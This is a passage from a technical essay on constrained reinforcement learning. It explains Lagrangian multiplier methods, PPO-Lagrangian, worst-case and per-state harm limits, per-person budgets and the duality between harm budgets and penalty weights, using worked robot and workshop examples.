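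For the multiplier to stay within reasonable limits, at least one policy should do strictly less harm than the budget allows. Mathematicians call this Slater's condition. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ has an expected harm of at most $d - \xi$, where $\xi$ is a positive margin. Since $\pi^*$ does at least as well as $\bar\pi$ at the price $\lambda^*$, its return must be at least $J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, and rearranging gives

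$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

In the workshop with $d = 8$, an agent that waits does no harm, leaving a margin of 8, and gives up 8 steps compared with returning the key. The bound is therefore $8/8 = 1$, exactly the weight above which the agent would switch to waiting. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the optimal multiplier is bounded in CMDPs generally, and restates the known result that swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the answer. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) notes that earlier proofs relied heavily on the margin, and uses new techniques to bound the multipliers when doing nothing leaves no margin.

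With a budget of zero, no policy can come in under budget, because harm costs are never negative. In the workshop, any $\lambda$ of 1 or more then makes waiting optimal, so the optimal multiplier has no upper limit. The update rule can raise the multiplier but can't lower it, because $J_c(\pi) - 0$ is never negative. If the agent still occasionally tries other behaviours, each one that causes harm raises $\lambda$ permanently. A company that promises no harm may find a tiny positive budget more practical.

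### PPO-Lagrangian

The version most researchers use as a baseline builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy while limiting how much the policy changes at each update. This version trains separate networks, called critics, to predict how much reward or harm is still to come from a given state. An action's advantage is the reward or harm that followed it minus the amount the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

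PPO-Lagrangian needs two critics and one extra number:

1. Choose a budget $d$ and a step size $\eta$. Set $\lambda$ to 0 or slightly above, and create a policy network, a reward critic and a cost critic.
2. Run the policy for a batch of episodes, recording the reward and harm cost at each step.
3. Average the total harm cost per episode to get an estimate $\hat J_c$.
4. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d))$.
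5. For each recorded action, use the critics to compute a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$.
6. Combine them into a single advantage: $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
7. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Adjust the policy to increase the average of $\min(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)$, where clip keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.
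8. Train the critics on the rewards and harm costs that followed each state, then go back to step 2.

Tessler and colleagues use a single critic to predict the combined total of $r - \lambda c$. Its predictions go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for $r$ and $c$ because $\lambda$ may change quickly.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the size of the updates under control. Without it, a multiplier of 99 could change the policy abruptly enough to ruin training. The division shrinks every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Reward gets a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm gets the rest, so a multiplier of 0 puts all the weight on reward, 1 splits it equally, and 99 gives reward 1%.

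SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a code library for this kind of training, gives default settings of $d = 25$, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. With the plain update rule, an average harm of 50 would raise $\lambda$ to $0.001 + 0.035 \times 25 = 0.876$. But SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step according to the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about 0.035 whether the excess is 25 or 2,500, so $\lambda$ rises only to about 0.036. Using the plain rule with SafePO's step size will therefore produce a very different training run.

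The defaults also measure harm in two different ways. SafePO updates the multiplier using the total cost of an episode, but calculates the cost advantages with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the weight of harm 100 steps later to about 37%. The agent can therefore underestimate delayed harm that counts in full when the multiplier is updated.

### From linear programs to code libraries

The mathematics predates its use with deep networks. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, published a year before the 1999 book that most papers cite, gave a Lagrangian treatment and a pair of linear programs that have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. Solving such a linear program requires the probability that each action leads to each state, which a robot learning by trial and error doesn't know.

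Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, turned the theory into a learning algorithm that updates the policy quickly and the multiplier $\lambda$ so slowly that the policy has almost finished adapting before $\lambda$ has moved much. Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from economics to show that the slope of $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$. Changing $\lambda$ also changes the best policy, but this doesn't affect the slope, because a small change in a policy that is already optimal has no first-order effect on its score. Training therefore only has to measure the harm to find the slope.

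*An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) extended the approach to problems with too many states to list in a table. Tessler and colleagues then applied it to deep reinforcement learning in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). In RCPO, the critic learns fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. The critic and policy use a discounted penalty, while the multiplier is adjusted using the limit the designer set, which may be on an average or a probability. Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within the limit, provided that a policy is within the limit whenever no small change to it would reduce the discounted penalty. Nobody can check this condition in advance for a large neural network.

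"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, RCPO, on six simulated robots whose average motor torque is limited to 25%. Strain on a motor isn't harm to anyone else, but the algorithm handles both the same way. The table gives the average torque and reward for two fixed weights and for the learned multiplier.

| Robot | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 100$ | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
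| Walker2d | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

A weight of 0.1 works well for the Ant, but it leaves the HalfCheetah with no reward and does not restrain the Swimmer. This supports the claim that a good weight for one robot can be useless for another. With the learned multiplier, harm slightly exceeded the limit on three robots and stayed within it on the others.

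The comparison favors RCPO more than it should. Tessler and colleagues tried only two other weights, 0 and 0.00001, so better ones may lie in the untested ten-thousandfold range between 0.00001 and 0.1. The Walker2d result is also odd. With no penalty, that robot used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364. It already met the limit, so the multiplier should have fallen to zero and had no effect, but the RCPO version earned less than a fifth as much.

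Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give fixed weights a much better chance. They tried 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten runs per weight, and picked the best weight for each cost limit. On the four navigation tasks, at limits of 10 and 25, the plain multiplier update finished closer to the limit than the best fixed weight in six of the eight cases. It finished within about 2 units of the limit in seven cases, though slightly over it in three. Setting a limit and learning the multiplier therefore more or less works on these tasks, and it takes one training run, whereas the search for a weight took 250, counting repeats. Spoor and colleagues stress that the method doesn't guarantee meeting the limit, and that neither a fixed weight nor a learned one gave the best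 results throughout.

Researchers can now use ready-made software for all this. *OmniSafe* (2023) describes a toolkit whose Lagrangian module works with PPO and several other algorithms, and *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses RCPO to keep reactor designs within operating limits. According to the toolkit's guide, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, results depend heavily on the starting multiplier $\lambda_0$ and the step size $\eta$. High values may leave the agent with little reward, and low values may let it break the limit. The designer therefore has to choose $\lambda_0$ and $\eta$ instead of $w$. In theory, these affect only how training reaches the final policy, whereas $w$ determines which policy it reaches. But training runs are finite, so a bad step size can spoil the final policy as well.

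### Impossible budgets and slack ones

When the neighbour's dog does its 3 units of damage and the budget is 2, even a delivery robot that always goes round is 1 unit over budget, so the multiplier rises by $\eta$ at every update without end. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and uses the multiplier's behaviour to diagnose whether the limit can be met. Zero means that the limit has no effect, a finite positive value means that the limit restricts the agent, and endless growth means that no policy can meet the limit.

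If the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps growing after the robot has learned to avoid the flowers, the robot has less and less reason to deliver parcels promptly, and the flowers are no safer. Once $\lambda$ reaches 99, PPO-Lagrangian gives deliveries only 1% of the weight in each policy update.

However, the speed of the growth shows how much too small the budget is. If $\lambda$ keeps rising by $\eta \times 1$ at each update, the budget is 1 unit too small. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves something similar for a different algorithm. When the limits are impossible to meet, the difference between that algorithm's successive iterates converges to the smallest change to the limits that would make the problem solvable.

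A multiplier can rise even when the budget is achievable, because the agent may not have discovered how to meet it yet. Roy and colleagues warn that multipliers can become very large while an agent is looking for a behaviour that takes a long time to find, which destabilises training. They therefore convert the multipliers into shares that, together with the main task's share, add up to 1. With many requirements, though, the main task's share falls to almost nothing during the search. They address this by making success at the task a requirement too, with its own multiplier.

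Tessler and colleagues allow for a maximum multiplier, $\lambda_{\max}$. If the agent never gets within the budget, the multiplier climbs to that maximum and stays there, so the agent is in effect trained with a fixed weight of $\lambda_{\max}$ on harm. Whoever chose that number may have regarded it as a technical setting, but it then determines how heavily the agent weighs harm to the people it affects against reward.

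A budget can also be too large. If the agent in the workshop has a budget of 100, it keeps the key, and the other agent loses 98 and never makes its box. The multiplier stays at zero because the harm is 2 units below the limit. A fixed weight of 0.05 would have made the agent return the key, which would have taken it one step.

Ray and colleagues defend this feature of budgets by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity further makes nobody meaningfully safer. That is believable for the strain on a motor or the distance between a car and a wall, but much less so for harm to the other agent in the workshop, which gains from every unit of harm avoided. A designer can keep penalizing harm within the budget by giving the multiplier a floor above zero, but then somebody has to choose the floor.

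## The case for limits on each episode, state and person

Suppose the harm budget in the workshop example is 8. If the agent returns the key every time, the other agent loses 8 in every episode. If the agent instead waits its turn in 45 episodes out of 49 and walks off with the key in the other 4, the other agent loses nothing in the 45 and 98 in each of the 4. The expected harm is still $98 \times 4/49 = 8$, so both policies meet the budget, but under the second the other agent goes without its box in about one episode in twelve.

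With a budget of 8, training would favour returning the key, because waiting takes the agent longer. With a budget of 20, the best policy returns the key in 13 episodes out of 15 and keeps it in the other 2. Each time the agent keeps the key, it saves one step and adds 90 to the harm done to the other agent.

Critics of average caps object to averaging harm over episodes. Expected harm also averages over the agent's possible starting states, and a budget that several people share allows all the harm to fall on one of them.

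### Limits on the worst episodes

Let $C$ be the total harm in a single episode. The usual budget limits its mean, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds a threshold:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le p$$

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider this most useful where there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. But it ignores how bad the failures are. If $p$ is 5%, the agent may do either 98 or 98,000 units of harm in one episode out of twenty.

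Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the mean harm in the worst fraction $q$ of episodes, for example the worst tenth. Chow and colleagues use a formula for it from the finance literature, which in this notation is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C-\nu)\big] \right\}$$

For the agent that keeps the key in 4 episodes out of 49 and otherwise waits, the minimum is at $\nu = 0$, and the mean harm in the worst tenth of episodes is $8/0.1 = 80$. For the agent that always returns the key, that mean is 8. The formula suits the Lagrangian method because, once $\nu$ is fixed, it contains only an ordinary expectation. Training can then adjust the policy, $\nu$ and the multiplier together.

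The strictest option is an almost-sure limit, which requires $C \le d$ with probability 1. The table shows the best policy in the workshop under each kind of limit, with the limit set to 20.

| Limit | How often the agent keeps the key | Its return | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean harm at most 20 | 2 in 15 | −24.87 | 20 |
| harm above 20 in at most 5% of episodes | 1 in 20 | −24.95 | 12.5 |
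| mean of the worst tenth at most 20 | 1 in 75 | −24.99 | 9.2 |
| harm never above 20 | never | −25 | 8 |

Under the strictest limit, the agent takes on average two-fifteenths of a step more per episode than under the loosest, and the other agent always gets its box.

A cap on average harm gives some protection against disasters. Because harm is never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall mean. If the harm cost counts accidents, a budget of 0.01 per episode keeps the chance of any accident in an episode at or below 1%. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to show that a limit on expected visits to unsafe states is a conservative substitute for a limit on the chance of visiting one. The objection to an average cap is therefore strongest when harm varies in size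 and the budget is large.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst episodes are in practice. They ran trained agents for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, and averaged the ten most harmful episodes. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, that average came to between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. (The highest figure comes from a single training run.)

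Eight of the nine combinations also broke the average cap, so they are poor evidence against average caps. The exception was CPO, the algorithm introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, on one task. Its mean harm was 19, below the cap of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while other algorithms earned about 25.

### Watching the budget run down

A hard limit on each episode creates a problem for an agent that can't remember how much harm it has done. Suppose an episode is now a full day of deliveries and the robot may do at most 20 units of damage a day, which allows one crossing of the garden but not two. When the robot reaches the garden gate, its position and its parcel look the same whether or not it has already crossed that day. If its policy depends only on those, it must cross with the same probability each time. Any probability above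 zero carries some risk of a second crossing, so the robot can guarantee that it stays within the limit only by never crossing.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, the remaining budget $z$ follows

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t)$$

While $z$ is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $z$ is negative, a large penalty replaces the reward on every step. The robot can now learn to cross when $z = 20$ and go round when $z = 0$. If harm comes in smaller, less predictable amounts, the robot can take risks early and become more careful as $z$ shrinks, because an accident that would stay within the budget with 15 units left would trigger the penalty with 2 left.

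The extra number also turns a limit on the day's total into a limit on every step, because harm stays within $d$ over the day exactly when no step does more harm than the budget remaining before it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best policy under a worst-case limit has to depend on past harm in this way, so the usual policy, which considers only the present state, isn't enough.

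With an infinite penalty, the method's best policy also solves the almost-sure problem, provided that some policy can meet the limit. In practice, a computer needs a finite penalty. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attributed to numerical problems. No test episodes went over budget on a simpler pendulum, but a few did on a harder navigation task. Even 500 test episodes without a violation would not show that the limit holds with probability 1, since that result is compatible with a true violation rate of about one in 170.

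In the double pendulum task, when Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. With the remaining budget included, they could train one agent on random budgets between 5 and 100 and choose the budget afterwards. A company could therefore lower the robot's daily limit after a complaint without retraining it.

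### Limits in every state

The same pendulum experiments show a second kind of averaging, across starting positions. Agents with an average cap learned to put the task first from some positions and safety first from others. The environment was deterministic, so luck during the episode didn't cause this difference.

A cap on average harm can concentrate harm in particular situations. Suppose half of all days are dry and half are wet. On a dry day, the shortcut through the garden saves the robot 1 step and does 4 units of damage. On a wet day, puddles on the pavement make the long way round much longer, so the shortcut saves 10 steps, but the wheels sink in and do 20 units of damage. The shortcut saves more steps per unit of damage on wet days, so with an average budget of 5, the best policy takes it on half of the wet days and never on dry ones. Expected harm on a wet day is then 10, twice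 the budget.

A state-wise constraint applies the limit separately to each state, or at least to each state in which an episode can start:

$$V_c^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every such } s$$

where $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected harm from state $s$ onwards. Each of these limits needs its own multiplier, so the Lagrangian becomes

$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_s \lambda(s)\,\big(V_c^\pi(s) - d\big)$$

With a limit of 5 on each kind of day, the robot may cross on every dry day, because crossing then does only 4 units of damage, so the dry-day multiplier is 0. On wet days it may cross one time in four, which requires a multiplier of 0.5. No shared multiplier can produce this policy. At 0.5 the robot stops crossing on dry days, even though the limit allows it, and below 0.25 it crosses every day. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues,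 2026) describes the same fault in larger problems, where agents with a single multiplier shared by all states are usually too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A robot has far too many states to list a multiplier for each, so a neural network has to supply them, and such networks are hard to train.

These limits apply to the average for each starting state, so a single episode can still do much more harm. On a wet day, the robot does either 20 units of damage or none, for an average of 5. A limit on the worst tenth of episodes addresses this, but *Feasible Actor-Critic* notes that it pools all the starting states and can leave some of them unsafe. A designer worried about both problems would need both kinds of limit.

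Some states also have no safe policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives the example of emergency braking at up to 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so if it starts 30 metres from an obstacle, it crashes under every policy. The multiplier for that state then grows without bound. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore imposes its limits only on starting states from which some policy can stay safe.

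### Allowing no harm at all

For some kinds of harm, any positive budget looks wrong. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive threshold confuses what the designer wants with a setting for the algorithm. The paper requires that harm never occur, which amounts to an expected harm of zero.

Existing methods handle a zero harm budget badly. A Lagrangian multiplier can't fall when the budget is zero, so the outcome depends heavily on its starting value. CPO ignores reward whenever the policy is over the limit and cuts harm as fast as it can. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, one state offers both a harmful action and a harmless, rewarding one. The agent should learn to go to that state and take the harmless action, but CPO never makes it more likely to go there than it was at the start, because it might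 still take the harmful action there.

Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, cuts harm more gradually. Like PPO, it limits how much the policy may change in one update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected harm that the current policy $\pi_k$ could reach within that limit. The new policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

and, subject to that, it maximises reward. The safety bias $\beta$ is the share of the possible reduction that the update must deliver. If expected harm is 20 and one update could bring it down to 12, a safety bias of 0.75 requires 14 or less and leaves some of the permitted change for improving the return. With $\beta = 1$ the rule is essentially CPO's.

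Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP this rule reduces harm to the lowest achievable level and, for $\beta$ below 1, finds the highest return available at that level. The proof assumes exact updates, which the practical version approximates by blending a step that raises reward with one that lowers harm.

SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms, all set to a harm limit of zero. The table gives results for four of the eleven on three tasks. The percentage is the share of episodes with no harm, and the other figure is the average return, counting episodes with any harm as zero.

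| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Goal | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% | 1.6, 68% | 860, 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5, 86% | 1.3, 47% | 510, 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 81% | 0.09, 79% | 72, 60% |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% | −1.3, 86% | 880, 100% |

Of these four, only SB-TRPO combines reasonable safety with a reasonable return on all three tasks, although CPO does just as well on the Hopper. A limit of zero is the worst possible setting for the Lagrangian methods, so Wagner and colleagues also tried the other algorithms with a limit of 15. The higher limit made them less safe for little extra reward on the easier tasks, and clearly less safe for a modest increase in reward on the harder ones.

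SB-TRPO aims to meet the hard constraint, but on Point Goal it still did some harm in about one episode in three. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deployment. They also assume that training happens in simulation, where harm done during training hurts nobody.

### Harm that the agent could not prevent

A car that starts too close to an obstacle can't meet a harm limit of zero, and it seems wrong to penalize it for a crash that no driver could have avoided. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) penalizes only the harm beyond what a default policy would have caused. For a vehicle, the default might be braking as hard as possible.

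Let $G$ measure how badly a policy breaks the safety limit from a given state onwards, with positive values for a violation. In simplified form, their measure is

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; G_{\text{agent}} - \max(0,\, G_{\text{default}})\}\big]$$

and they require $H$ to be zero in every state the agent visits. Suppose that braking would lead to a collision of severity 5. An agent that also has a collision of severity 5 has done no harm by this measure, and one that swerves into a collision of severity 8 has done 3. If braking would have avoided the collision altogether, the whole 8 counts. The agent gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, or for doing better than the default.

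The agent can always meet the limit in principle, because it can copy the default. This also solves the problem of the neighbour's dog, whose 3 units of damage made it impossible for the delivery robot to meet a budget of 2. If the default is to stay at the depot, the dog does the same damage whether or not the robot goes out, so none of it counts against the robot.

The comparison has to expose both policies to the same random events. Suppose the default policy is to brake, which leads to a collision of severity 4 on any road, while the agent's manoeuvre avoids the collision on a dry road but leads to one of severity 8 on an icy road. If the two roads are equally likely, both policies have an average severity of 4, so comparing averages shows no harm. Comparing the policies on the same road shows an excess of 4 on ice and none on dry ground, which gives an expected harm of 2. Vaskov and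 colleagues therefore run the default policy in a simulator with the same random events that the agent faced.

They tested the idea on a simulated rover with uncertain grip and on a lorry parking its trailer, and started many of the vehicles in positions where the default policy would have broken the safety limit. On the rover task, the best version of their constraint led to harm in 2% of runs, compared with 5% to 10% for four conventional constraints. On the trailer task, a different version was best and led to harm in 11% of runs, compared with 16% to 20%. The success rates are more persuasive, because the agents trained to minimise $H$ might be expected to score well on it. The same two versions reached the goal safely in 99% and 93% of runs that started from manageable positions, slightly more often than any conventional constraint.

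All of this depends on the default, so Beckers and colleagues' objection to default actions applies here too. If the default is to brake hard, an agent that does so has done nothing wrong by this measure, even if it causes a pile-up behind the car. Vaskov and colleagues considered using a default level of welfare instead, but judged a default policy more suitable for moving vehicles, where designers would have to work out the right level from the vehicle's dynamics anyway.

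### A budget for each person

Suppose the robot's round now passes two gardens. Crossing Ana's garden saves 4 steps and crossing Ben's saves 8, and each crossing does 20 units of damage. The company can set one shared budget of 20 for both owners or a separate budget of 10 for each.

| Budget | Harm to Ana | Harm to Ben | Steps saved | Weight on Ana's harm | Weight on Ben's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
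| 20, shared | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0.2 to 0.4, the same for both | 0.2 to 0.4, the same for both |
| 10 each | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the shared budget, the robot crosses Ben's garden on every round and leaves Ana's alone. A unit of damage counts the same whoever suffers it, and Ben suffers all of it. With separate budgets, the robot crosses each garden on half of its rounds. Each owner's limit now has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, and the robot maximises

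$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

where $J_i$ is the expected harm to person $i$. Ben's multiplier has to be twice Ana's, because damaging Ben's garden saves twice as many steps. To give the two owners equal protection, training has to weight their losses unequally.

The higher weight goes to whoever the agent has most to gain from harming, so it isn't favouritism, though it may look like it. The weights also depend on facts unrelated to Ana or Ben. If the city builds a path behind Ben's house, so that crossing the garden saves only 2 steps, Ben's multiplier falls to 0.1 while the cap on harm to Ben stays the same.

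*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) uses per-person limits of this kind in a simulated mobile phone network. Moving a phone from one base station to another can briefly interrupt its owner's service, so each user has a separate cap on such moves. The training reward subtracts a separate penalty for each user's interruptions. Penalties alone can't guarantee that each cap holds in every run, so the trained system also blocks any action that would break one.

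Separate budgets also have problems. The robot must be able to identify whom it has harmed, which is easier for garden owners than for people it passes on the pavement. A budget of 10 each for a thousand owners allows 10,000 units of damage in total, so the company may want a shared cap as well. The weight on each person's harm is then the shared multiplier plus that person's own multiplier. If every personal cap has to hold in every episode, the method of Sootla and colleagues adds a number to the state for each person, which makes learning harder.

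### What stricter limits cost

The usual objection to all of these proposals is that stricter limits reduce the return and may be impossible to meet. Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of constraint and conclude that requiring safety with probability 1 usually gives more safety and less reward. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can be too restrictive for some applications.

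*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a later version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent has three routes to its goal and a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. Under a hard limit, the agent must always take the third route and earns 3. The paper reports a return of 4 under an average limit, but it makes the agent take each route at least a tenth of the time and uses a penalty to determine the rest. An agent free to choose could take a costlier route half the time, for an average cost of 4 and an average return of 5.5. Compared with that, the hard limit reduces the return by almost half. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on how badly a cost of 5 harms the people affected.

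In larger problems, tightening the limits can reduce an agent's return without making it safe. Tetteh and Fleming tested four ways of controlling the worst episodes in a navigation task with many hazards, including adding the remaining budget to the state and penalising the predicted worst cases in each state. As they tightened the limits, the return fell towards zero, but harm in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. None of the 17 agents they plotted met the limit.

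The results were different for robots running under a speed limit. On the two running tasks where the worst episodes had been most severe, several methods brought those episodes within the limit while keeping a good return. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower average budget, so controlling the worst cases doesn't always require a specialized method. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results depend on how often an agent can be both safe and successful. The running robots had many such episodes to learn from. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were rare or earned little, perhaps because the hazards lay where the agent needed to go.

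Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. An agent that learns only from the worst 1% of its episodes gets one useful example in every hundred, and *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the training signal can become proportionally noisier as that fraction shrinks. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by estimating the spread of harm across all episodes. It uses Cantelli's inequality, under which harm with variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds its mean by $k$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+k^2)$. For the agent that keeps the key in 4 episodes out of 49 and otherwise waits, the variance is 720 and the bad outcome is 90 above the mean, so the bound is $720/8820 = 4/49$, which equals the true probability. With most other patterns of harm, the bound is higher than the true probability, and an agent trained to respect it gives up more return than the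 limit requires.

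## Whether a budget and a weight are the same choice

In each policy step, an agent with a harm budget trains on the reward $r - \lambda c$, just as it would with a fixed weight of $w = \lambda$. A theorem matches every budget to a weight, but fixing that weight at the start, instead of learning it during training, doesn't always produce the policy that the budget calls for.

### Policies as visit counts

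The argument for the match describes a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state and action, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking that action in that state:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

These shares add up to 1, and they are enough to work out both the return and the expected harm:

$$J_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \qquad J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

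Expected return and expected harm are both weighted sums over the occupancy measure, so a half-and-half blend of two occupancy measures has exactly the average of their returns and the average of their harms. Blending action probabilities doesn't work this way. Suppose a robot must open a gate before it can cross a garden. One policy opens the gate and crosses. Another leaves the gate shut and would turn back if it found the gate open. Averaging their action probabilities gives a robot that opens the gate half the time and then crosses half the time, so it crosses on only a quarter of its trips. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a robot that opens the gate half the time and always crosses once it is open, because the second policy never reaches an open gate. This robot crosses on half its trips.

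In these terms a CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear limits:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The second line requires the time spent in a state, minus the arrivals from earlier steps, to equal the starts there. Dividing the solution's $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of each action there. Szepesvári (2020) shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that even a policy that uses the full history has the same occupancy measure as some policy that considers only the current state. An agent with a budget on average harm therefore needs no memory, although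 it may need to randomise.

### The frontier and its slope

Let $F(d)$ be the highest return available with an expected harm of at most $d$. The reward-harm frontier is the plot of $F(d)$ against $d$. It never falls, because any policy within a smaller budget is also within a larger one. It is also concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. This is because blending two policies' occupancy measures blends their harms and returns in the same proportions. For example, an equal blend of the best policies for budgets of 10 and 30 has a harm of at most 20 and a return halfway between theirs, so $F(20)$ is at least the average of $F(10)$ and $F(30)$.

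Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this concavity to connect budgets to weights. Pick any weight $\lambda \ge 0$ and find the highest penalised score that any policy can reach with it. A policy with harm of at most $d$ then has a return of at most

$$\max_\pi \big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)\big] + \lambda d$$

On the plot, this bound is a straight line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the frontier and never goes below it. Each weight gives a different line, and the duality gap at a budget $d$ is the vertical distance at $d$ between the frontier and the lowest line. A dent in the frontier would leave a gap, because every line would pass above it. A concave frontier has no dents, so at every budget some line touches it and the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for bounded rewards when some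 policy does strictly less harm than the budget allows (Slater's condition).

The slope of the line that touches the frontier at $d$ is the shadow price, the return gained per extra unit of budget. Where the frontier has a corner, several lines touch it, so the shadow price can take a range of values. Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and budgets give the same set of trade-offs. They add that the relation between the weight and the budget is complicated, and that stating the budget is often much simpler than finding the weight.

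A neural network can't represent every policy, so in practice a gap can open up. Paternain and colleagues bound it by

$$\big(B_0 + \lambda B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible task reward and harm cost on one step, $\epsilon$ measures how badly the network can misrepresent a policy's action probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the shadow price of a slightly tighter budget. With both maximums at 1, a price of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible return of 100. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they forced it to act identically across large blocks of squares, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn the task. They also concede that the networks in common use often output only an average action and perhaps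 a spread, which falls short of what the theorem needs.

### Prices in the workshop

In the workshop example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, harm is again the second agent's shortfall from −25. Keeping the key does 98 units of harm, returning it does 8, and waiting does none. The frontier through these three points rises by 1 step per unit of harm up to a budget of 8, then by 1/90 of a step per unit up to 98, and is flat after that.

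| Budget | Best policy | Return | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
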